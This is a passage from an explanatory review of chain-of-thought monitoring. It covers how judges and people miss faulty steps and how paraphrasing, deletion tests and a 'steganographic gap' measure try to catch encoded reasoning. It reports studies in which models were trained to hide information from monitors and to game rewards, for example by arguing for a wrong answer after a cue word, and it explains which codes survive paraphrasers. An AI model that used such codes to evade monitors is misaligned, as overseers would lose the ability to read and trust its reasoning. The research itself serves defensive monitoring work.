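Hidden reasoning can also leave a gap in the visible argument. In the invented weekday example, the trace goes from "only the remainder matters" to "Friday" without giving the remainder. For a judge, the missing division would be a better reason for suspicion than the idle remark "Time flies."

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges notice such problems. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human checkers had approved every step, and replaced a step near the middle of each with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the earlier text. The judge either saw the text up to that step and had to say whether the step followed, or saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step.

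| Judge | Recognised the faulty step | False alarms on sound steps | Found its exact position | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| **o4-mini** | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were much better at checking a step singled out for them than at searching a whole solution. When searching, even the most careful judge reported a fault in 40% of sound solutions. The faulty steps that o4-mini missed had a lower density of mathematical symbols than those it caught (0.14 compared with 0.24), so errors were harder for it to detect in ordinary prose, which is also where an irrelevant-looking remark would appear.

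Judges were worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the three judges' average scores were still 2.9 to 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps, so it isn't a human standard. Mittal and Arike think the judges took smooth text as a sign of complete reasoning. All three judges date from 2025, and they were given one fixed prompt per task, so newer models or better instructions might reduce these errors.

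### Human readers

People don't seem to be better at this than judges. Levy and colleagues gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on primary-school mathematics. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and exactly one of the four would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin.

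Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or experience with AI made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% for Qwen3-32B's, which is below chance.

This result is weaker evidence against monitoring than it first appears. The models always wrote their most likely next token, so a tiny change could make them write a different sentence that was almost as likely. In the sprint example, the deletion may only have changed the order of the model's steps on an easy problem. Both models solved all the problems anyway. The test shows that people can't predict what a model will write next when a sentence is missing, but it doesn't measure whether they can recognise the steps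 that determine the answer to a difficult problem.

People agree much more about what kind of step they are reading. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. In *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two graduate students marked where mathematical reasoning changes direction, with a kappa of 0.74. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), annotators sorted 84 passages into eight types of operation with a kappa of 0.67, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the passages.

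Agreement isn't always that high. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.29 on traces from a reasoning model and 0.15 on traces from a non-reasoning model. A different labelling scheme raised kappa to 0.48 for the reasoning model.

A detector could use such labels to recognise sentences that state plans or changes of direction, and treat a large effect on the answer from them as normal. But a model could then hide information in those sentences.

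### Harmless reasons for a mismatch

None of these studies counted how often an ordinary step looks irrelevant and still changes the answer, but we can roughly estimate how many steps could qualify from Du and colleagues' figures. With its longer reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 300 steps for a typical problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and about 0.5% of them, or one or two per trace, were consequential. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses some real jumps.

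The number of those steps that count as mismatches depends on how relevance is scored. Both self-checks in the geometry problem serve the task, so a judge rating usefulness would score both as relevant, and neither would be a mismatch. But a judge predicting how important each step is to the answer could easily underrate the second self-check, which would produce a mismatch even though nothing was hidden.

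Ordinary reasoning can produce a mismatch in at least five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Harmless cause | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Change of plan** | "Let me try this another way." | Does the gain appear only once the model carries out the plan? |
| **Cue to backtrack** | "Wait." | Does the model then correct a visible error? |
| **Format cue** | "So, to sum up:" | Without it, do rollouts still end in a valid answer of normal length? |
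| **Damage from the edit** | Any sentence | Does changing the model's internal states have the same effect as changing the text? |
| **Lucky turn** | "Let's look at n = 7 first." | Does the visible work on that case explain the gain? |

Format cues are the easiest to test because the evidence is in the output. In Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers, the steps that stated the final answer were most often consequential. Du and colleagues think the model, with its longer reasoning mode off, often makes up a wrong answer at the very end. A phrase that makes a model stop and answer could therefore determine the answer without containing any information about it.

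A plan should have little effect on the answer until the model acts on it. If researchers force an answer right after the sentence and accuracy has already jumped, though the text shows no calculation, a change of plan is a poor explanation for the jump. If accuracy hasn't jumped, the sentence may still reflect hidden reasoning, because a hidden partial result might also need further steps before it helps.

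Cues to backtrack are common among the steps that affect the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers, with the longer reasoning mode off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the types of step that most often affected the answer. If a word like "Wait" only prompts the model to recheck its work, another expression of doubt should work about as well, and the error the model then finds should be visible in the text.

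Damage from editing is harder to measure. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of facts about made-up words and state each intermediate result. They then changed one of those results. Editing the written word switched the final answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal states at that word in one middle layer, without changing the text, did so in 76.9%.

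On matched cases the gap was 11.4 percentage points, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a step matters. Some of the gap may come from the limits of their method, because replacing the internal states for the original fact in the question should have changed the answer every time but worked in only 83% of cases.

A lucky choice is the hardest kind of ordinary mismatch to distinguish from hidden reasoning. When a model has to pick a case to try first, it may pick a helpful one by chance, and the choice will look arbitrary to a judge. An examiner can substitute other cases and check whether the visible work on each one accounts for the result. But this check may miss hidden reasoning, because the models in the packing puzzle hid their running count in the same kind of arbitrary choice while their visible work on each packing was sound.

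## Paraphrasing as a defence against encoded reasoning

A developer who suspects that a model's reasoning contains a hidden code can try to disrupt it without first finding it. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrites the reasoning in different words, and the original model continues from the rewritten text. This should preserve the ordinary meaning but remove anything the model encoded in its choice of words, punctuation or layout. In tests since 2023, paraphrasing has worked against many simple codes in the wording. It works badly against information that depends on what the text means, and it sometimes removes details the model needs for legitimate reasoning.

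### How many bits wording can hold

A choice between N equally good options can hold log₂ N bits of information, so a choice between two synonyms can hold one bit. In the invented weekday example, the model has to store a remainder between 0 and 6, which takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Suppose it writes "So only the remainder matters". It could replace "So" with "Thus", "only" with "just", and "matters" with "is important". These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the sentence, or 3 bits, which is enough to store any of the seven remainders without changing the sentence's meaning.

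How much gets through a rewrite depends on how closely the new choices follow the old ones. If f is the probability that the paraphraser changes a two-way choice, the number of bits that each choice still carries is

C = 1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

A paraphraser that picks between synonyms at random changes half the choices on average (f = 0.5), and none of the hidden information survives. If it changes only a quarter of the choices, 0.19 bits per choice survive, or 0.57 bits for the whole sentence. If it swaps every word for its synonym, f is 1 and all 3 bits survive, because the swap only reverses the code. The new wording therefore has to be independent of the old wording, and changing many words doesn't guarantee that.

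Longer texts offer many more choices of what to write. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) estimated that these choices amounted to about 783 bits in answers averaging 1,274 characters, which the small model Llama2-7B-Chat gave to general instructions. Some of the choices affect the meaning, so a code couldn't use them all, but it would need only a small share.

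A long hidden calculation has to pass its partial results forward through the text, so a developer can try to disrupt it by rewriting each part of the trace before the model starts the next. The model can still use a code within one part, but only the information that survives the rewrite reaches later parts.

### Scoring a paraphraser by what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt define encoded reasoning as the use of steganography to hide relevant intermediate steps in generated text. Their definition covers only codes that look innocent, so it describes steganographic reasoning rather than encoded reasoning in the broader sense.

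They first showed that a model could learn a very simple form of encoded reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with a user's political views, which it could infer only by working out which election the user's biography referred to. Without intermediate steps, it matched the user's views 54% of the time. This rose to 80% when it learned to begin its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for an election year. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no benefit, so the gain came from the code, not the extra tokens. In two of the six training runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately.

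To evaluate paraphrasing, they didn't rely on what models of the time could learn. They built the best hiding schemes they could and measured how much of a message survived:

1. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover the string.
4. A judge compares the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

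If the decoder recovers the whole string with probability p, the estimated number of bits that get through is

C = n − p log₂(1/p) − (1 − p) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p))

The messages were about 4 to 30 bits long. Before paraphrasing, some schemes conveyed several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers, almost every scheme conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt equate to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that reduced answer quality the most still conveyed more than 1 bit.

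These averages can hide rare successes. For a 30-bit message, a score of 2 bits means that the complete message survives about 8% of the time. If each message had an independent 8% chance of surviving, a hidden calculation that needed three in a row would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. But a model that only had to get one password through could sometimes succeed.

The defence also works only if the paraphraser can't read and preserve the code. A paraphraser told to keep all the information in a text might carry over a hidden message that it could decode. Roger and Greenblatt therefore used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite answers from GPT-4. On algebra questions, the rewritten answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker model could restate reasoning better than it could produce itself.

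Paraphrasing may become harder if the strongest models pull far ahead of the best model that can't use hidden codes. The weaker model might fail to follow the reasoning well enough to restate it. Advanced models might also find better codes than those designed for these tests. On the other hand, the test schemes could rely on separate programs and a code agreed in advance, which a model might not manage within its own reasoning.

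### Using paraphrase as a test

Researchers can also use rewriting to check whether a model relies on a code, since its accuracy should fall if the rewriting destroys something it needs. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the same model and sets of questions as in their filler experiment. Another model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought without seeing the question, which was meant to keep it from adding reasoning that led to the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest and answered.

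They didn't reword whole chains of thought because the model almost always stated its answer near the end. A paraphraser would have kept that answer, and the model could have repeated it.

Accuracy after rewording closely matched the original on almost every set of questions, so the model's gains from reasoning probably didn't come from information in its phrasing. Roger and Greenblatt took this as evidence that models of the time didn't use encoded reasoning for mathematics and logic, which is why they had to train the behaviour into a model themselves.

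As with the filler dots, the algebra questions provide most of the evidence, because reasoning barely helped on the other sets. The chains also averaged only four sentences, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for hundreds of sentences.

Anthropic still relied on the same logic in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, and Liu and colleagues used it to build a paraphrasability score from the change in probabilities after rewriting. But accuracy can stay the same after paraphrasing either because the text contained no code or because the code survived.

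### Signals that survive

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested how easily a code can survive. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly signalled one fact about the applicant, and to approve or reject each loan from the summary alone. The signal let the model make the expected decision every time, whereas the applicant's finances alone would have allowed only about 70% accuracy.

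The experiment tested six signals separately, with 1,000 summaries rewritten for each. One of the two paraphrasers made light changes, using a prompt adapted from earlier work on mathematical reasoning. The other was told to disrupt every kind of hidden signal while keeping the content. The table shows how often the model still made the expected decision. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Where the signal was | Original | Light rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
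|---|---|---|---|
| **Formatting (two signals)** | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| **Wording and grammar (two signals)** | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| **Meaning (two signals)** | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewriting fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive paraphraser did much better on formatting and wording, but the 38% accuracy is well below 50%, which suggests that the rewriting partly reversed the signal, as in the synonym example where f is above 0.5. A decoder designed for this reversal could invert its reading of the signal and be right 62% of the time.

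Neither paraphraser had much effect on signals carried by the meaning of the text, because a paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves those signals, however much it changes the words. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information encoded in the choice of reasoning steps also survives ordinary paraphrasing. A paraphraser designed to target the choice of steps removed much of this information, but a defender would first have to know or guess that the information was encoded there.

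These findings are consistent with the low figures from Roger and Greenblatt. The loan decision required only one bit, which a summary could repeat throughout, and this fits within their limit of about 2 bits per answer. A few bits per kilobyte are still too little for most long hidden calculations.

Anwar and colleagues also caution that they planted their signals by training directly on examples. Codes that emerge on their own may be noisier and easier to break, and mathematical reasoning may offer fewer ways to vary the meaning than a loan summary does. Their experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

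The packing puzzle gives a more direct reason for concern about hidden calculations, because an accurate paraphraser has to report the same items in each packing and so would preserve the secret count. Paraphrasing also offers little protection against filler tokens unless it shortens the filler.

### Translating a code instead of erasing it

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to make coded text readable. They used models that had learned to track coin flips with code words, and measured how much a trace improved two models' answers. One had written the trace and knew the code, and the other had learned the same task without it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

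gap = improvement for the model that knows the code − improvement for the model that doesn't

The trace raised the first model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The second model gained only about 8% as much.

They then trained a small paraphraser to reduce this gap, with a penalty if its rewriting changed the first model's answer. It nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the trace more useful to the second model. In effect, it learned to translate the code words into language both models could use. A comparison paraphraser trained without the reward for closing the gap did not achieve this.

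A translation is more useful to a monitor than an erased message, because it shows what the model was computing. But the training required a model that already knew the code, and the test covered only one simple task with a few code words.

### Training with the paraphraser in place

A developer could use a paraphraser throughout training or only once the model is in use. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes a benefit of using it during training. If the model's reasoning drifts into language the paraphraser can't parse, the paraphraser will garble it and the model will earn less reward, which encourages the model to keep its reasoning readable.

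The same training pressure can teach the model to encode its reasoning in ways that survive paraphrasing. If the paraphraser is fixed, any code that happens to survive helps the model earn rewards, so training strengthens it. Schulz cites a 2024 experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models learned to pass hidden information past a paraphraser when the researchers explicitly trained them against it.

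Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance doesn't fall, that is some evidence that the deployed model isn't using encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, Schulz proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that the second will disrupt a code adapted to the first.

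This seems most promising for codes that exploit one paraphraser's habits, such as words it never changes. It would help much less with information encoded in the meaning of the text, because every accurate paraphraser has to preserve that meaning.

### What rewriting costs

At October 2023 prices, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite everything GPT-4 wrote would add 5% to the cost. The delay was a bigger problem, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewriting would make each response take 50% longer. A paraphraser ten times as fast as the main model would add about 10% to the response time.

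The effect of paraphrasing on answer quality depends on the task. For general instructions, it reduced the answers' win rate against reference answers, as scored by a judge, by 8%, even when the answers contained no hidden message. For the algebra questions, the loss was small.

Rewriting a trace partway through is riskier, because the model has to continue from text it didn't write. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open-weight reasoning models. They took problems every model had solved, rewrote each model's trace up to a chosen point, and let the model continue from there eight times. They compared rewriting with six other changes, including false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia.

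The models usually still reached the right answer, but rewriting reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. This is surprising because the paraphraser had instructions to preserve the content, and a manual comparison of 100 rewritten traces with their originals suggested that it did.

The likely cause was a loss of caution. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt, with phrases like "let me check", compared with about 7% in rewritten text and about 8% in what the models wrote next. The models seem to have copied the more confident style and checked their work less. Adding "Wait" after an early rewrite raised by about three percentage points the share of logic problems that models solved in at least five of eight attempts.

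Rewriting also changed how long the models reasoned. Traces became about 60% shorter for three models and 22% to 44% shorter for four others. The other two wrote more than three times as much as before, although one of them did so after every kind of change.

Zhou and May found a much smaller drop in accuracy when they rewrote complete traces. They removed the line that stated the answer and asked the model to work it out from the remaining text. Accuracy was within about 1% of its level with the original reasoning. The traces already contained most of the work, so a loss of caution could do little harm. Forbidding written reasoning altogether lowered accuracy much more, by 20 to 43 percentage points depending on the model and test.

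The larger performance losses found by von Recum and colleagues are more relevant to a defence against hidden calculations, because a paraphraser has to intervene before the model has finished reasoning. They also count against Schulz's proposal to deploy the model with an unfamiliar paraphraser, because the less the new style resembles what the model saw in training, the more it may disrupt honest reasoning. If it does, a drop in accuracy would not show that the model had been using a code.

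Aggressive rewriting can also introduce factual errors. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare samples of the loan summaries with their rewritten versions. It found damaged content in 16% of the aggressively rewritten summaries (12% to 24% across the six signals), but only about 3% of the lightly rewritten ones. In one case, "$11,457" became "more than $11,000". In another, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, which made them twelve times too high.

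These errors had an uneven effect on decisions. On 2,000 summaries without any hidden signal, aggressive rewriting reduced the accuracy of a separate model's decisions only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on loans the model should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on loans it should have approved, so the small drop in the average understates the effect on rejections. Vague wording had removed some of the evidence against applicants.

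Computer code presents a similar problem. When two function calls work equally well in either order, their order can carry one bit. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a paraphraser may not be able to analyse the program well enough to determine whether it can safely swap them. Even if a paraphraser flags a large prime number used for encryption as a possible message, it may be unable to generate a replacement.

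One proposal is to penalise the original model for choices that are hard to paraphrase. The model would have to follow a strict coding style, take prime numbers from a standard library and use well-known examples instead of inventing its own. These rules would give it fewer ways to encode reasoning, but they would also restrict it when it had a good reason to choose something unusual.

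## Separating the effects of presence, meaning and wording

Paraphrasing shows whether a model depends on the exact wording of its reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model needs the meaning of the text, or whether any text in the same place would work as well. Researchers can separate these effects by also testing the model with the text deleted, and with irrelevant text of the same length in its place. Liu and colleagues based scores on the three edits and tested them on models they had trained to reason in known faulty ways. Each score responded to the fault it was designed to detect, but the signal for encoded reasoning was weak, and the coded text was odd enough for a reader to notice without a score.

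### What each edit removes

Deleting text removes its wording, meaning and token positions at once. The model didn't need the text if the answer stays the same, but any of the three could be responsible if it changes. Replacing the text with irrelevant text of the same length restores the positions, which shows whether the model needs the content or only some text to compute over. A paraphrase also restores the meaning, so any remaining change in the answer comes from the new wording or the paraphraser's mistakes.

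The table shows the pattern to expect from four kinds of reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | Text deleted | Irrelevant text of the same length | Text paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | Answer changes | Answer changes | Little effect |
| **Encoded** | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| **Filler-based** | Answer changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| **Post-hoc** | Little effect | Usually little effect | Usually little effect |

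Liu and colleagues make no firm prediction for the last two entries in the post-hoc row. A model that has already computed its answer shouldn't need the text, but a strange passage just before the answer might still change it.

The encoded row applies only if the paraphraser destroys the code. If the code lies in the choice of reasoning steps, as in the experiments by Zhou and May, it can survive paraphrasing and produce the same pattern as healthy reasoning.

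The result of deleting a model's reasoning also depends on the method. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two. One gives the model solved examples that contain no reasoning and has it answer directly. The other keeps the reasoning in the examples and replaces only the model's own trace with "... So the best answer is:". The second is probably easier for the model, because it can still learn from the examples how to approach the problem. A model could therefore seem to need its trace under one method but not the other.

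### From probabilities to scores

Liu and colleagues take the answer a model gave and measure how likely the model is to give it again after each edit. Let p be the probability of that answer after the original trace, d after deletion, r after replacement with irrelevant text, and w after paraphrasing. The three scores are:

Necessity = (ln p − ln d) / −(ln p + ln d)

Substantivity = (ln p − ln r) / −(ln p + ln r)

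Paraphrasability = (ln w − ln p) / −(ln w + ln p)

Each score lies between −1 and 1, and zero means the edit made no difference. Paraphrasability reverses the subtraction so that a higher score is always healthier. In a healthy trace, Necessity and Substantivity should be clearly positive, because the answer depends on the trace's content, and Paraphrasability should be near zero.

Suppose paraphrasing lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.10. The logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, so Paraphrasability is (−2.303 + 0.105) / (2.303 + 0.105), or −0.91. That seems right for such a large drop in probability.

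But a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 already gives −0.50. The reason is that the score depends only on how many times larger −ln of the probability becomes. If it becomes k times larger, then

Paraphrasability = (1 − k) / (1 + k)

When p falls from 0.99 to 0.97, −ln p triples from about 0.010 to about 0.030, so the score is −2/4. The table shows how much the score for a change depends on the level of confidence.

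| Probability before | Probability after | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.33 |

A loss of two percentage points near certainty counts as much as a fall from 50% to 12.5%, and counts more than a fall from 10% to 1%. A model could easily become two points less sure because the paraphraser's style was slightly unfamiliar. Necessity and Substantivity have the same problem, so anyone using the scores should also look at the raw probabilities.

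### Models trained to show each fault

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues built model organisms from Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Binary Alternation:** find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate.
- **Calendar Arithmetic:** count the business days between two dates, or work out a date from an offset.
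- **Largest Island:** find the largest connected group of 1s in a grid.

They chose tasks that seemed to require written reasoning. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, got 15–18% right without a chain of thought and at least 92.5% with one. For each task, they trained four versions of Olmo on 5,000 examples each:

| Version | What it learned to write before the answer |
|---|---|
| **Healthy** | Correct reasoning |
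| **Encoded** | The same reasoning, with numbers and key terms replaced using a fixed codebook |
| **Filler-based** | Reasoning about a different task, such as dates when the question was about a binary string |
| **Post-hoc** | Ordinary reasoning, but with the correct answer already in the prompt |

The filler-based version comes closest to the mismatch, because its text reads as sensible work but has nothing to do with the question.

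Liu and colleagues measured the scores at four points during training and compared them with the original model's scores. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. On all three tasks, Necessity identified the post-hoc version, Substantivity identified the filler-based version, and Paraphrasability identified the encoded version.

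The paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and then faded, most visibly on Largest Island. Liu and colleagues point out that the encoded and filler-based versions were hard to train without losing accuracy, which might explain some of the unexpected results. The formula may also have contributed to them. If paraphrasing cuts the probability by 2%, the score is −0.50 when the model starts at 0.99 but only −0.02 when it starts at 0.60. A model that became less sure of its answers during training would therefore seem less dependent on its wording, even if paraphrasing still cut the probability by the same percentage. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested only the finished model could miss a code that was easier to detect earlier in training.

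The signal was also small. In a check with two paraphrasers and two styles of rewriting, the encoded model's average Paraphrasability was between −0.02 and −0.05. For an answer that started at 0.90, a score of −0.048 means a fall to 0.89. Individual traces' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.06. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the coded traces in the clearest setting would have scored above zero. Averages over many traces can still reveal such a small difference, but a single trace's score is weak evidence of whether that trace is coded.

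The signal was weak probably partly because the code words were mostly nouns and numbers. In Largest Island, the digits 1, 2 and 3 became "minnow", "salmon" and "tuna", an island became a "reef" and a row became a "latitude-band". A paraphrase meant to preserve the meaning would probably keep "tuna", which would leave the code intact.

The codebooks also limit what the test can show about hidden reasoning. Calendar Arithmetic used "sol-day" for Monday, Binary Alternation used "ko" and "pa" for 0 and 1, and any reader would notice the mentions of fish in a grid puzzle. The text was encoded but not steganographic, so the experiment didn't test whether the scores can find a code in innocent-looking text. An auditor would not normally have a prompt containing the full codebook and a worked example, but the prompt included them when the model wrote its trace and again when Liu and colleagues measured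 the effect of paraphrasing.

The tests for the other two faults were also easier than real cases would be. In the deletion test, the post-hoc version still had the answer in its prompt and could copy it, which made low Necessity almost certain. A model that had silently worked out its own answer might be less confident without the text.

The filler-based version had learned to answer after irrelevant reasoning, so swapping in other irrelevant reasoning was bound to make little difference. Low Substantivity doesn't show that the model computed anything while it wrote, because a model that couldn't do the task at all would be equally unlikely to give the right answer after either text. Hidden computation is a reasonable explanation only if deleting the text also makes the right answer less likely.

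### When a single token is enough

An experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* shows that even that combination can have a harmless cause. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two primary-school mathematics questions in one prompt. The model wrote a trace for each question and then both answers, but its reward depended on the second answer. The experiment tested whether training would teach the model to hide work on the second question in its reasoning about the first.

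A GPT-4o monitor rated how much of the first trace was relevant to the second question, and a high rating reduced the model's reward by up to a tenth of the amount given for a correct answer. The model learned to avoid this penalty by writing an almost empty first trace, and it answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly.

When the researchers deleted the first trace, accuracy on the second question fell to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place fully restored accuracy. The model's accuracy therefore depended on having something in that position, regardless of what the trace said. The deletion result alone would have looked like the warning sign, because text that seemed irrelevant to the second question was affecting its answer.

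One token allows very little computation, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the model used it as a cue. The model had learned to solve the second question after a first trace, and omitting that trace broke the format it had learned.

The results still match the filler-based row of the table, so that pattern can't distinguish hidden computation from a format cue. Varying the length of the replacement would help. A cue is the better explanation if one token works as well as a hundred, but if accuracy rises steadily as the filler gets longer, as it did for the small models trained on 3SUM, the model is more likely to be computing at the filler positions.

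Baherwani and colleagues also tried a reward that shrank as the second trace took up a larger share of the text. They hoped the model would move its work on the second question into the first trace. Instead, it padded the first trace with long reasoning about the first question. Deleting that padding didn't lower accuracy on the second question, while deleting the second trace did. The deletion test was enough here to show that the long first trace had no effect on the second answer.

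### Comparing two readers of the same text

The wording test is harder to interpret than the other two. Anwar and colleagues argue this about the version Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic collected correct reasoning from the trained model and had another model paraphrase it. Anthropic then trained one copy of the earlier base model on the original text and another on the paraphrases. If both copies did equally well, the trained model's ability probably did not depend on a code in the original wording.

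Anwar and colleagues object that the copies would also do equally well if the code survived paraphrasing or if neither copy learned to use it. If the copy trained on paraphrases did worse, the paraphraser might have removed either a code or just some of the reasoning.

Their alternative is the steganographic gap, which they also used to train the translating paraphraser described earlier. It leaves the text alone and compares how much the trace helps two readers: the Receiver, which may know a code, and the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Neither may write any further reasoning before it answers. To make results comparable across tasks, Anwar and colleagues divide the gap by the Receiver's improvement. If I(R) and I(S) are the two improvements in accuracy, then

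normalised gap = 1 − I(S) / I(R)

The normalised gap is 0 if the trace helps both models equally and 1 if it helps only the Receiver. In the coin-flip task, the Receiver gained 52 percentage points, and a Sentinel that knew only one of the two code words for each side of the coin gained 37. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − 37/52, or 0.29.

Anwar and colleagues first checked the measure on reasoning they had partly ciphered themselves. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote ordinary traces for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coin flips. The researchers always gave the Receiver the original traces. For the Sentinel, they put each word through Rot13 with a chosen probability. Rot13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png". It doesn't change digits, so they first wrote numbers out as words.

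When the Sentinel was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words ciphered to 1 with all of them ciphered. This confirms that the measure tracks the difference in what two readers can use. It doesn't show that the measure can find a code that a model invented, because the Receiver in this test read plain English and had nothing to decode.

When the Sentinel was a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was negative for lightly ciphered text. The smaller model was worse than the Receiver at answering without the trace, so it gained more from seeing it. The gap therefore reflects differences in ability as well as knowledge of a code.

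The gap also depends on the question the two models have to answer. When the researchers left the digits unciphered, the gap stayed near zero for predicting the answer, since the digits alone were enough. They also inserted sentences expressing awareness of being tested into some traces and asked the two models to detect them. On that question, the gap grew sharply as the researchers ciphered more words, so an auditor who checked only answer prediction would have missed it.

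Unlike paraphrasing, the gap can reveal codes hidden in a text's meaning. In the loan experiment described earlier, the Receiver did 27 to 52 percentage points better than the Sentinel on all six kinds of signal, including the two meaning-based kinds that survived both paraphrasers.

Some of that advantage was unrelated to a code. When the signal was the capitalisation of headings, the Sentinel scored 48%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries, apparently because the style was unfamiliar. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its score to 65%.

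Text that isn't coded can also produce a large gap. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for answering correctly while making an untrained model less likely to reach the right answer from the same trace. This is close to rewarding the steganographic gap directly. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The cue word led the trained model to return to its earlier answer, while the untrained model followed the argument to the wrong conclusion. Every sentence was readable, but a reader could not tell which ones the trained model would act on.

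Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of loan applicants, using a negative tone for one nationality and a positive tone for another. An untrained model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries as well as the trained model did, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. By their definition, the tone was not steganographic because any capable model could use it. A human reviewer might still not notice that the tone indicated nationality.

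Finding a suitable Sentinel for a released model is difficult. A less capable Sentinel inflates the gap, while a closely related one may be able to decode part of the text. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because they could partly decode text from a related model. A model that detected the test could also deliberately perform badly when given its own code. Using several Sentinels would help with the first two problems, and hiding their identity would make it harder for the model to choose how badly to perform.

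### Applying the tests to one sentence

The scores and the gap apply to whole traces, but someone looking for a mismatch needs to know which sentence is responsible. No published study appears to have used deletion, irrelevant replacement and paraphrasing together on single sentences to find hidden reasoning. In the closest experiment, an error injection, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in a trace whose code they already knew.

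Nikankin and colleagues made all three edits to single steps, but in ordinary mathematical reasoning, to find out whether steps have different roles. For the irrelevant replacement, they repeated "Let me think..." and added dots until it had as many tokens as the original step. A fourth edit kept the text but replaced the model's internal states for the step with an average from ten unrelated contexts.

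In five open-weight models, the great majority of these edits did not meaningfully affect whether the model answered correctly, and the results of the four edits were highly correlated. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since a model can usually recover what it needs from other steps. Deletion and filler generally disturbed the later internal states more than paraphrasing did, but these differences did not sort the steps into types.

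A test for hidden reasoning would therefore have to stop the rest of the trace from compensating for the edit. One way is to cut the trace off after the edited sentence and let the model continue. In the invented weekday example, 94 of 100 rollouts ended in Friday with "Time flies." in place. The table gives idealised results for this example under three explanations.

| Why the sentence helps | Deleted | "Nice weather." | "It is raining." | "Time passes quickly." |
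|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Its meaning** | 58 Friday | 58 Friday | 58 Friday | 94 Friday |
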